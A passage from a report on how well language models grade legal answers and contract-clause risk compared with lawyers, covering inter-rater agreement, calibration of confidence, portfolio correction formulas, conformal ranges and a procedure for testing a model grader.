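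### Will the dispute go to court?

The closest match to grading risk on an ordinal scale is a study of disputes, not contracts. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play the parties and a mediator in 330 real Chinese civil disputes. Graders then read each exchange and used a five-level scale, from very low to very high, to rate the risk that the dispute would end in litigation. They also graded how far the parties had reached a consensus and how satisfied each party would be.

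A different group of three legal experts graded 50 cases on each of three measures. All nine experts had passed China's national legal qualification exam. The models DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus graded the same cases. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| Measure | Two experts | Model and expert majority | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation risk | 0.613 | 0.672 to 0.704 | 0.679 to 0.765 |
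| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.519 to 0.541 | 0.820 to 0.905 |
| Satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.229 to 0.358 | 0.409 to 0.557 |

The models matched the experts best on litigation risk, which is encouraging for risk grading, although this risk was probably easier to grade from the transcripts than it would be from a clause. The bargaining stopped when the parties agreed, confirmed that they disagreed or ran out of rounds, so a grader could often see whether the dispute was unresolved. The text of an indemnity contains no comparable evidence of whether anyone will sue over it.

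The three models agreed with one another far more than with the experts. A company that ran all three would see nearly unanimous grades and might mistake this agreement for accuracy, although each model matched the experts only moderately well.

The table's two columns measure different things, so the models' higher figures for litigation risk don't show that models grade it better than experts. The experts' figure measures agreement between one person and another, while the models' figures measure agreement between a model and the majority of three people. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so it is easier to match than any one expert's grade.

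### How much a majority helps

The size of this advantage is easier to calculate for pass-or-fail grades. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models research questions of US law, after checking whether a model could grade the answers. Three attorneys and three model judges graded 45 answers to 15 questions against a list of requirements, such as reaching the correct conclusion or citing a particular statute. This gave 341 pass-or-fail items.

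| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Agreement | Share passed | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys, compared in pairs | 0.644 | 83.4% | 67.7% (majority) | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 | 86.5% | 60.7% | 10.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.715 | 87.4% | 66.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.726 | 87.4% | 61.0% | 9.7% | 2.9% |

Every model has a higher kappa than the attorneys, but a fourth attorney might have scored higher still. Suppose that half of the items deserve a pass, and that each attorney is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Kappa between two graders is then

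κ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

where p and q are the shares of items that each grader gets right. For two attorneys, this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, almost exactly the figure in the study. The majority of three attorneys is right 97.2% of the time, so a fourth attorney, no better than the others, would have a kappa of 0.8 × 0.944 = 0.76 against it. That is above all three models. If 68% of the items deserve a pass, as in the study, the answer is nearly the same.

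Real attorneys share some mistakes, which would make their majority less accurate and lower the fourth attorney's score. The models could therefore be slightly worse than an attorney, equally good or slightly better. The baseline is also uncertain, because the paper's table describes 0.644 as agreement between pairs of attorneys, as the calculation assumes, but its text describes it as agreement with the majority. If the text is right, the models did outperform the attorneys.

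A fairer comparison would compare the model's agreement with each attorney to the attorneys' agreement with one another, but Drozdov and colleagues don't report this. They found that when an answer had to meet every requirement to pass, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 86.7% of answers, slightly below the attorneys' baseline of 87.9%, so its apparent lead disappears.

The study used GPT-5.4 as its judge even though Gemini had the higher kappa. Gemini and Claude were stricter than the attorneys, and wrongly failed about three items for each one they wrongly passed. Each answer had around nine requirements, so a slight tendency to grade each one too strictly can fail a good answer. The same problem arises when a model grades a contract that passes only if every clause is rated green.

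The attorneys who wrote the questions kept only those whose answers were objective enough for other attorneys to accept, so part of the agreement comes from the choice of questions. A legal team has to grade its debatable clauses too.

### German exam answers

German law students write long case solutions that apply each element of a legal rule to the facts in turn. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had human reviewers and GPT-5.4-mini grade 45 of these solutions out of 100 points on ten criteria. For each of 15 cases, one solution came from a person, one from a person using AI and one from a model. Three human reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing who had written it.

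The model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its kappa was 0.60 on whether a solution should pass. Its average bias was only −0.01 points because scores that were too high and too low cancelled out. The typical gap between its score and the reviewers' average was 10.8 points, enough to move a solution with a score of 55 below the pass mark of 50.

By a rough estimate, that gap is no larger than another human reviewer's would have been. The highest and lowest of the three human scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. If the reviewers' scores follow a normal distribution, a fourth reviewer would differ from the average of the first three by about 13 points.

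GPT-5.4-mini agreed less with the reviewers on solutions written by a model, where the correlation fell to 0.64. Five other model judges also matched the reviewers less well on those solutions. Nagl and colleagues also formally tested whether a judge could replace a reviewer, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. On solutions written by people, with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five reviewers, which is enough to pass. On solutions written by models, it failed the test against all five. The test is imprecise with so few reviewers, and the 95% interval for the three-in-five result runs from 15% to 95%.

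If the same drop occurs with contracts, a grader that performs well on clauses written by lawyers may perform worse on clauses written by a model. A legal team that receives both kinds should test the grader on each separately. This possibility also makes the lack of human grades in Narayanan and Singh's study more serious, because models wrote every clause in it.

Agreement was highest on criteria such as whether the solution reached the right result and spotted the issues, and lowest on formal correctness and terminology. This is probably because the graders had a reference solution that settled the result and the issues, but had to rely on their own taste for wording and presentation.

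### Human rights cases

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result for model judges. GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three model judges then compared the analyses with the Court's reasoning. They recorded whether each of four legal steps was present and graded from 1 to 5 how fully the analysis dealt with it.

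Each judge matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step was present. A grader that always answered "yes" would have done about as well, because the students found the steps present in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt.

On the 1-to-5 grades for completeness, Krippendorff's alpha among the three model judges was 0.41. The correlation between each judge's grades and the students' average grade was only 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with one another but can't replace people.

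The students are a shaky standard, however. Their own alpha was 0.09. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of their grades, mostly 4s and 5s, and note that the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Whatever the reason, such a low alpha limits how well any judge could do. If 0.09 is roughly the correlation between two students, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives the average of three a reliability of

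3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students' grades had in common would then have a correlation of only √0.23 = 0.48 with their average. Against that maximum, 0.33 is fairly good and 0.16 is still poor. The study therefore can't show whether the judges missed something that competent lawyers would see or the students' grades contained too little information to match.

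The judges and the students did agree on which of the three prompts produced the best analyses and which produced the worst. Average grades over many cases can be reliable even when individual grades are not. A legal team could use such a judge to choose between two contract templates, but letting it decide whether a particular clause needs a lawyer would be risky.

### The examiner whom no model agreed with

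A model can agree with most lawyers and still miss a view that some of them hold for good reasons. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found a clear example in their Thai bar-exam study, which also tested whether models repeat their scores. Three qualified examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers, using the same official grading rules and reference answers.

The official rules were clear on how to grade ten answers, which covered two of the three questions. On these answers, the examiners agreed with one another as closely as three leading models did among themselves, with an alpha of 0.75 for each group. The third question, about when a director's act binds a company, was harder to grade. Some candidates reached the correct result but cited only the general rule, and not the separate section on outsiders who act in good faith, which decided the case. The rules give 0 to 1 points for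 a correct result with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify how to grade a correct result that lacks the decisive citation.

Two examiners gave 6 to 8 points to answers that showed an understanding of the outcome but didn't name the rule, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The examiners' alpha on the five answers to this question was −0.34. Both approaches are coherent, because such answers do show understanding, but a lawyer who can't name the rule arguably hasn't justified the outcome.

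Of the 26 models, 22 gave average scores in or near the majority's range, and three fell between the majority and the strict examiner. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came near the strict examiner, but its scores weren't consistently in that examiner's range. The 22 included models of every size and price range and from every developer in the test, so switching to a different or more expensive model would probably not have reproduced the strict examiner's view.

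Teams usually choose the model judge whose grades are closest to the examiners' average, which makes this worse. Suppose three examiners give an answer 7, 7 and 1.5 points, an average of 5.2. A model that gives it 7 is 1.8 points from the average, and one that gives it 1.5 is 3.7 points away. The team would reject the second model, even if the strict examiner's view is legally sound.

This result comes from one question, one dissenting examiner and only a few contested answers, so it doesn't show how often models miss minority views. But it shows why asking more models is a poor substitute for asking another lawyer. If a rubric doesn't specify how to grade a liability cap with a vague exception, five models may all give it a 2 while a lawyer who has seen such an exception fail gives it a 4. The team would do better to decide how to grade such clauses and add that to the rubric, since models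 and examiners agreed well where the rules were clear.

### Do models apply rules more strictly than judges?

A validity grade should predict what a court would do, which isn't always what the written rule requires. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested this difference with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping others to commit war crimes. The experiment varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding or overturning the conviction. It also varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, by describing him either as regretting the violence and working for reconciliation or as mocking the court.

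Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, although it was legally irrelevant, and they gave little weight to the earlier decision. GPT-4o instead followed the earlier decision and ignored the defendant's character, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Tests with other models gave largely the same result.

Posner and Saran leave open whether this makes the model a better or worse judge. For a validity grade, the more practical concern is that a model could apply the rule correctly but mispredict what a court would decide. In the New York hosting deal, the exclusion of liability holds if the provider was merely careless but not if it was grossly negligent. If the lost data ruins a small family business, a judge might be more willing to call the provider's conduct gross negligence. A model that didn't account for this would overestimate the chance of enforcement and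 so understate the provider's exposure.

That application is speculative because a war crimes appeal differs greatly from a commercial dispute, 31 judges are a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. It is also hard to foresee, when the parties sign, which of them a judge would find more sympathetic.

Raina and colleagues describe a related weakness in a newer model, GPT-5.4. In one case, Turkish prison authorities withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, and the Court accepted the restriction because checking large numbers of loose pages would burden staff unreasonably. GPT-5.4 went through the required legal steps but gave too little weight to this practical point, and two of its analyses got a low grade for that step. Across all 22 cases, it predicted the Court's decision correctly 77% to 82% of the time, while always choosing "violation" would have been correct 77% of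 the time.

But models aren't strict in every respect. Nearly all of the model judges in the Thai study were lenient about the missing citation that the strict examiner penalized. In the human rights study, Claude Opus 4.7 graded conciseness about half a point lower than the students did, and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded it almost half a point higher. A team therefore has to measure the severity bias of the model it uses on the dimension it wants to grade, because it can't correct for strictness in advance by making every model's grades a little milder.

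### Narrow questions and broad judgements

Agreement in these studies depends heavily on how much of the answer the rubric and reference material settle. In the mediation study, the experts and the models both did worst on satisfaction, which requires guessing at a person's feelings. The German reviewers and the model agreed more on whether a solution found the right issues than on its style. The Thai examiners agreed with one another except on a point that the rules left open. The specific requirements in Legal Research Bench produced some of the highest kappas, although its questions were also chosen to have objective answers.

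Comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within them, because the studies use different measures and the people they compare models with range from law students to experienced practising attorneys. Raw agreement can also be high on a narrow question because the answer is almost always yes, as it was for the steps in the human rights cases.

For contracts, this suggests breaking a broad grade into smaller questions. "How large is the customer's liability exposure?" could become:

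- Is there a cap on the provider's liability?
- What share of the contract value is the cap?
- Which losses fall outside the cap?
- How large is the realistic loss on the stated claim?

A model and a lawyer should usually agree on the first two. The third can be difficult if the exceptions refer to other clauses. The last still requires judgement about the business, and it can determine the whole grade. Breaking up the question won't remove disagreement, but it shows where the model and the lawyer differ, so the lawyer can check an estimate of $300,000 instead of arguing about whether the clause is a 3 or a 4.

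A model and a lawyer should find it easier to agree on the illustrative remediability scale than on the validity scale. Before signature, the easiest cure is normally to redraft the clause, and both graders can see that. Validity is harder to agree on because it often depends on how a court would apply a word such as "reasonable".

### Grading an answer and grading a clause

Most of the evidence on models and lawyers concerns grading the quality of an answer, not the risk of a clause. Graders had a reference solution for the exam answers, the Court's judgment for the human rights analyses, and a list of requirements by experienced attorneys for Legal Research Bench. In each case, someone else had already worked out the law, and the grader had to compare a text with the result.

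A model that grades a clause usually has to work out the law itself, and Legal Research Bench suggests that this is harder than checking an answer. The same kind of model that could check answers nearly as well as an attorney often couldn't write a complete one. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 13 models, met every requirement and cited valid sources on 42.9% of the questions with search tools and 8.7% without them. Newer models may do better, but a high score for checking answers is still weak evidence of how well a model would grade a clause without being given the legal analysis.

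Legal risk, unlike quality, also depends on which party is assessing the clause. A well-drafted exclusion of liability can be safe for the provider and disastrous for the customer. A good exam answer is good for everyone. Narayanan and Singh's scale falls between quality and risk, because it grades whether a clause allocates risk in a commercially plausible way but doesn't grade each party's exposure separately. A lawyer for the customer could accept that a clause is clear, lawful and normal for the market, and still refuse to let the client sign it.

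## Are the grades calibrated?

A grader is calibrated if people can take its grades and confidence figures at face value. For contract risk, that involves three separate checks:

- Levels: the model gives each level as often as lawyers do, and to the same clauses.
- Confidence: of the grades that the model gives with 90% confidence, about nine in ten match the lawyers' grades.
- Likelihood: of the clauses that the model gives a 95% chance of enforcement, courts enforce about 95%.

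A model's grades can agree with lawyers' grades and still be poorly calibrated. If the model copied a group of lawyers exactly, it would also copy their overconfidence about what courts will do.

### Does the model use the levels as lawyers do?

The model and the lawyer gave each grade to a similar number of the 100 clauses graded earlier, but often not to the same clauses. The table groups the clauses by the model's grade and shows how the lawyer graded the clauses in each group.

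| Model's grade | Lawyer: low | Lawyer: medium | Lawyer: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (69 clauses) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Medium (22 clauses) | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| High (9 clauses) | 22% | 22% | 56% |

When this model grades a clause as high risk, the lawyer agrees only slightly more than half the time, and would agree less often in a portfolio with fewer high-risk clauses. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration depends on both the model and the set of cases.

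Model judges often avoid the ends of a scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, with about 100 drawings at each level from 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one level of the reference score 92% of the time. But all the models gave too few 0s and 5s, and showing GPT-5 five example drawings for each level didn't remove the problem. Small errors matter near a cut-off. A score of 3 or less counts as a sign of impairment, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3 or less to 72% of the drawings whose reference score was 4 or 5. Similarly, a contract grader that gave a 3 to every clause that should get a 4 would be within one level on those clauses, but a lawyer who read only the clauses graded 4 would see none of them.

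Models that grade essays show the same pattern. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), models scored exam essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, they gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this difference comes from grouping the essays by their human scores. The essays with the highest human scores include some that the humans overrated, so even an unbiased second grader would tend to score them lower.

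*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* allows for this by comparing human raters with each other. For each level that one rater's grades rose between student essays, the other's rose by only half a level on average. The model judges compressed the scale even more. Human raters put 25.4% of their grades in the top two levels, while no model judge put more than 9.3% of its grades there on any of the six traits.

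Grades can also bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated chatbot answers from 1 to 10. The answers that people preferred nearly always scored high, often above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. A legal team therefore has to check how often its own model gives each risk level.

### Does 90% confidence mean 90%?

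*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines calibrated confidence with this condition, which must hold for every value of p:

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

Here c is the reported confidence, and Y is 1 if the answer is correct. Suppose the model reports its confidence in each of the 100 grades, and these confidences fall into three groups.

| Reported confidence | Clauses | Grades matching the lawyer's | Gap |
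|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 42 (84%) | 11 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0 points |

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct grades on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here, two points fall below the diagonal because the model is overconfident in those groups.

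Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives the formula as

ECE = Σ (|B_k| / N) × |acc(B_k) − conf(B_k)|

where |B_k| is the number of answers in group k, N is the total, acc is the share correct and conf is the average confidence. For the table, this is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.085.

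*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so the paper also subtracts accuracy from average confidence. In the example, this gives 83.5% − 75% = 8.5 points of overconfidence. In a group of only 20 clauses, the share of correct grades can easily be 11 points off by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero.

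Confidence figures can have a low ECE and still not be useful. The model gets 75% of the grades right, so if it reported 75% confidence for every clause, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could use the figures to decide which grades to check. The figures in the table are too high, but they do help with that decision. The 50 grades with the highest confidence are right 84% of the time, and the other 50 are right 66% of the time.

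### Asking the model how sure it is

Software can get a confidence score by asking the model, by reading its token probabilities or by running it several times. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A vendor that attaches confidence scores to its grades should therefore disclose how it produces the scores.

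*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) is the closest legal test. It gave three AI systems 60 short scenarios about Indian contract law. Each system had to give a verdict and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

| System | Correct, of 60 | Average confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
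| Perplexity | 46 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI gave a confidence of at least 9 for all its wrong answers, so a rule that sent only answers below 9 to a lawyer would have caught none of them. All three systems did worst on ten questions about a 2018 change to the law on forcing a party to perform a contract. One question was whether the change applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court had recalled its own ruling on this point, leaving it unsettled, but Meta AI treated it as settled with a confidence of 10.

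John and colleagues prompted each system to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court justice and reach a definitive verdict, which may have raised its confidence. They don't present their results as a formal measure of calibration.

Changing the prompt can reduce calibration error. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had ten models judge whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. With an ordinary prompt, calibration error ranged from 8.0% to 17.7%. Hsiao then told the models that they had been consistently overconfident and asked them to argue both sides before deciding. The error fell for every model, mostly because of the warning. But it fell less for GPT-5.4 (from 12.7% to 9.1%) than for the older GPT-4.1 (from 11.2% to 4.4%), so a team can't assume that the same wording will work as well on its next model.

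Stated confidence can also be too low. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), people checked a model's classifications of patients' treatments. Once they had checked 63% of the patients, the error rate among the rest was below 5%. The error rate estimated from the model's stated confidence didn't fall below 5% until they had checked 84%, so a team relying on that estimate would have checked about a fifth of the patients unnecessarily.

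### Token probabilities and repeated runs

When a model grades a clause "high", the probability it gave that token can be used directly as its confidence in the grade. But many providers don't reveal token probabilities. Hsiao reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.4 returns them only in some configurations, and for at most five tokens, which is barely enough for a five-level scale.

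A probability read after the model has explained itself can also be misleadingly high. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o rated chatbot answers from 1 to 9. The standard deviation of its probability distribution over the ratings averaged about 0.8 points without written reasoning and about 0.3 when it gave its reasons first. Once the model has written its reasons, they nearly settle the grade, so the probability no longer reflects the chance that it would have read the clause differently.

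Running the model several times on the same clause shows how often it reaches the same grade, because its reasoning can differ between runs. If four of five runs grade a clause as high risk, the confidence in that grade is 80%. But five runs can only measure confidence in steps of 20 percentage points, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear 100% confident.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three methods, using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for repeated runs, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for token probability. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. The paper concludes that none of the methods is reliable enough by itself to decide when a model shouldn't answer. No such comparison appears to exist for contract grades.

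### Using the whole distribution

Suppose a model gives a clause a 10% chance of being low risk, 50% medium and 40% high. Reporting only the most likely grade, medium, would hide the 40% chance that the clause is high-risk. A team that sees all three probabilities could send a clause to a lawyer whenever the chance of "high" passes a threshold. If missing a high-risk clause costs twenty times as much as a lawyer's check, the threshold should be about 5%, provided the probabilities are calibrated. This rule doesn't assume anything about the distances between risk levels.

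Averaging the levels by their probabilities requires assigning each level a number, but the average can still be better for ranking. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of chatbot answers and found that the average picked the better answer more accurately than the most probable grade in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because the most probable grades often tie. For contracts, this supports using the average to order a lawyer's queue more than it supports using it as the grade. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that scores based on the distribution usually did better than the single most probable grade.

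The ranked probability score (RPS) measures how good a distribution over ordered levels is. The formula is

RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)²

where F_k is the probability that the model gives to level k or lower, and O_k is 1 if the lawyer's grade is at level k or lower and 0 if it isn't. The sum covers every level except the highest, and a perfect score is 0. In this example, the lawyer grades a clause high, so O_k is 0 for both low and medium.

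| Model's probabilities (low, medium, high) | Low or lower | Medium or lower | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50%, 40% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10² + 0.60² = 0.37 |
| 50%, 10%, 40% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50² + 0.60² = 0.61 |

Both distributions assign 40% to the correct level, but the second scores worse because it puts more of the remaining probability on "low", two levels away. The Brier score, which adds the squared error for each level separately, is 0.62 for both.

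The RPS can also be applied to ordinary grades by treating each one as a 100% probability. The model's grades for the 100 clauses have an average RPS of 0.28. This is barely better than the 0.30 from giving every clause the same percentages, the lawyer's overall shares of 70% low, 20% medium and 10% high. The difference is small because each of the model's grades implies complete certainty. If the team replaces each grade with the percentages from the first table, so that "high" becomes 22% low, 22% medium and 56% high, the average falls to 0.21. That figure slightly overstates the improvement because the percentages come from the same 100 clauses.

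### Do the risks occur as often as the grades imply?

Checking whether likelihood grades are calibrated requires data on outcomes, and contracts provide little of it. Most clauses never cause a dispute, and when a dispute settles, nobody learns what a court would have decided. The clauses that courts do rule on are probably not typical.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 clauses a 95% chance of enforcement, and courts would in fact enforce 950 of them. If the parties fight to a judgment over 2% of the enforceable clauses and 20% of the unenforceable ones, courts will rule on 19 enforceable clauses and 10 unenforceable ones. They will enforce only 66% of the clauses they see, so the model will look badly overconfident even though its estimates were right. But if companies give up whenever they know a clause is unenforceable, few such clauses will reach court, and an overconfident model may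 look accurate.

A company can check the likelihood of a loss more directly, from its own record of claims. But this takes years, and the estimate is imprecise when losses are rare. If 3 of 100 contracts lead to a loss, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. That range overlaps three of the five likelihood levels on the UK's National Risk Register.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested the outcome probabilities that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave from the facts of 200 decided cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Saka works for the legal AI company JudicialMind. The Court had found a violation in exactly half of the cases. The models' ECE was 0.158 and 0.205, so their probabilities were typically off by 16 to 20 points. They were better at ranking cases, and when given one with a violation and one without, they gave the violation case the higher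 probability 83% and 85% of the time. A simple program based on word frequencies did about as well. The judgments are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Saka then combined the models' assessments of individual facts using formulas that assumed a violation in 90% of cases. That rate matches the full collection but not the balanced sample, and the ECE rose to about 0.46 for both models. A contract grader could go wrong in the same way if it were used on ordinary contracts with a rate of failed clauses taken from reported court decisions.

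### Correcting the total for a portfolio

Companies also want totals, such as the share of clauses in their old contracts that are high-risk. Simply counting the model's flags gives a biased answer, but a sample graded by experts can correct it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which researchers first used for medical screening tests:

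θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the corrected share and p is the share that the model flags. The sensitivity, q₁, is the share of high-risk clauses that it flags, and the specificity, q₀, is the share of other clauses that it leaves unflagged. In the 100 clauses, the model flagged five of the ten high-risk clauses and left 86 of the other 90 unflagged, so q₁ is 0.50 and q₀ is 0.956. If it flags 20% of a large portfolio, the corrected share is

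(0.20 + 0.956 − 1) / (0.956 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.34

or 34%. In a portfolio of 10,000 clauses, the model flags 2,000, of which about 1,700 are high-risk. It misses about 1,700 more. The correction estimates how many it missed but can't identify them, so it is useful for budgeting a repair project but not for choosing which clauses to repair.

On the original 100 clauses, the model flagged nine as high-risk and the lawyer flagged ten. The totals were close because high-risk clauses were rare enough for the model's false alarms to nearly cancel out its misses. With these error rates, the two cancel exactly when 8% of clauses are high-risk. The model flags too few clauses when the share is higher than that and too many when it is lower.

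The estimate of 34% is also very uncertain, because the sensitivity comes from only ten clauses. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 60%. If the lawyer had graded 50 high-risk clauses and 50 others, with the same error rates, the interval would be about 18% to 46%. The team would need to find the extra high-risk clauses without using the model's flags, because searching only flagged clauses would leave out those the model misses and make its sensitivity look close to 100%.

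The correction still works if high-risk clauses are more common in the portfolio than in the sample, as long as the model's error rates are the same in both. Those rates can differ between kinds of contract. Suppose the model finds 50% of high-risk clauses in a sample of supply contracts, but 80% in a portfolio of NDAs. The true share is then 21%, but the team would still report 34%. If the model flags less than 4.4% of a large portfolio, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible and suggests that the sample's error rates don't apply.

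Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used model judges to compare two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.53 on one model's answers but only 0.18 on the other's. Using the same correction for both models could produce a confident result that favored the worse model. A company that wants to know which of two subsidiaries has riskier contracts should therefore have lawyers grade a sample from each.

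Fiedler also advises more caution with any estimate from a weak judge. The formula divides by that same quantity, so a small value makes the corrected share unstable. In the clause example the value is 0.456, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of 2.2 points in the corrected share.

### Ranges of grades

Conformal prediction replaces a single grade with a range of levels that should include the lawyer's grade at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The simplest version first measures the difference between the model's grade and the expert's on each clause in a sample. Across the 100 clauses, the difference was zero on 75, one level on 22 and two levels on three. The method sorts these differences from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × 0.90, rounded up, where n is the number of clauses. Here that is the 91st, a difference of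 one level.

Every new grade then becomes a range that extends one level each way. "Low" becomes "low to medium" and "high" becomes "medium to high", but "medium" becomes all three levels, so that grade no longer gives any information. Versions that use the model's probabilities can give narrower ranges for clear clauses than for doubtful ones.

The 90% is an average over all clauses. In this sample, giving every clause the range "low to medium" would include the lawyer's grade 90% of the time but miss all ten high-risk clauses. Saka avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for each outcome, but that requires enough examples of each. With ten high-risk clauses, a 90% target has to allow for the largest miss among them. That miss was two levels, so every range would include "high".

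Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods, which put a range around a model's rating, here on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranges were meant to include the human rating 90% of the time. The method they considered the best balance gave mixed results for GPT-4o mini's ratings of news summaries. For factual consistency, the ranges averaged only 0.68 points wide and included the human rating 92% of the time. For coherence, they averaged 2.62 points on a scale that spans four, which is wide enough to suggest that people should do the grading.

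Two methods designed for ordinal scales often produced ranges that included the human rating far less often than intended, in one case only 14% of the time. Sheng and colleagues split the data at random, so the sample resembled the test cases, and the failure probably came from how they adapted the methods to the ratings. A team should therefore set aside some clauses graded by lawyers and count how often the ranges include those grades.

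The ranges can also correct a severity bias. GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings were off by 1.98 points on average, while the midpoints of the ranges were off by 0.49. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to several model judges, with a separate range for each.

A legal team could let software handle a clause when the range contains only one risk level and send the rest to a lawyer. Saka tested a similar rule on 1,000 human rights cases, using word frequencies instead of a language model. The system was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided by itself. But the paper's figures imply that it decided only about 16% of the cases, and always answering "violation" would have been right 90% of the time.

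All these methods assume that new clauses and the graded sample are, in effect, random draws from the same pool. A new type of contract, a change in the law or an update to the model can break that assumption, and the software will still label its ranges "90%" even if that figure is no longer accurate.

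## How should a model grader be tested before a legal team relies on it?

Whether a model grades well enough depends on what happens to a clause after each grade, so a legal team should settle that before it tests anything. A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Decide what each grade will trigger, such as signature without a lawyer's review.
2. Write the rubric, including the party, the governing law and the facts a grader needs.
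3. Have at least three lawyers grade a sample of clauses independently, without seeing the model's grades.
4. Compare the model with the lawyers on each dimension separately.
5. Set the level at which a lawyer must read the clause.
6. Repeat the test on contracts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The first step is to decide which errors matter most. Drozdov and colleagues chose a judge whose errors in each direction nearly balanced, which keeps a benchmark's totals fair. But a team that lets clauses graded low-risk skip review should usually prefer a model that errs toward grading too harshly.

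The third step needs several lawyers because one lawyer's grades can be unusual. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. Only 42% of the grades fell within one point of that exam's average grade.

The first round of grading will probably expose unclear instructions. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compared human and model answers to a checklist for assessing studies of post-traumatic stress, revised the items that caused disagreement, then tested the new version in other fields as well. A legal team could use disagreements over supply contracts to revise its rubric, then retest it on software licences.

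### The alternative annotator test

For the fourth step, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a formal test of whether a model matches the other experts about as well as one of the experts does. The test makes an allowance in the model's favour because the model is cheaper.

Suppose lawyers A, B and C and a model grade the same 100 clauses for liability exposure. For each clause, the team first counts how many of the other two lawyers A matches, then does the same for the model. If A grades a clause 2 and B, C and the model all grade it 3, the model does better on that clause. The team then repeats the comparison with B and then C in A's place.

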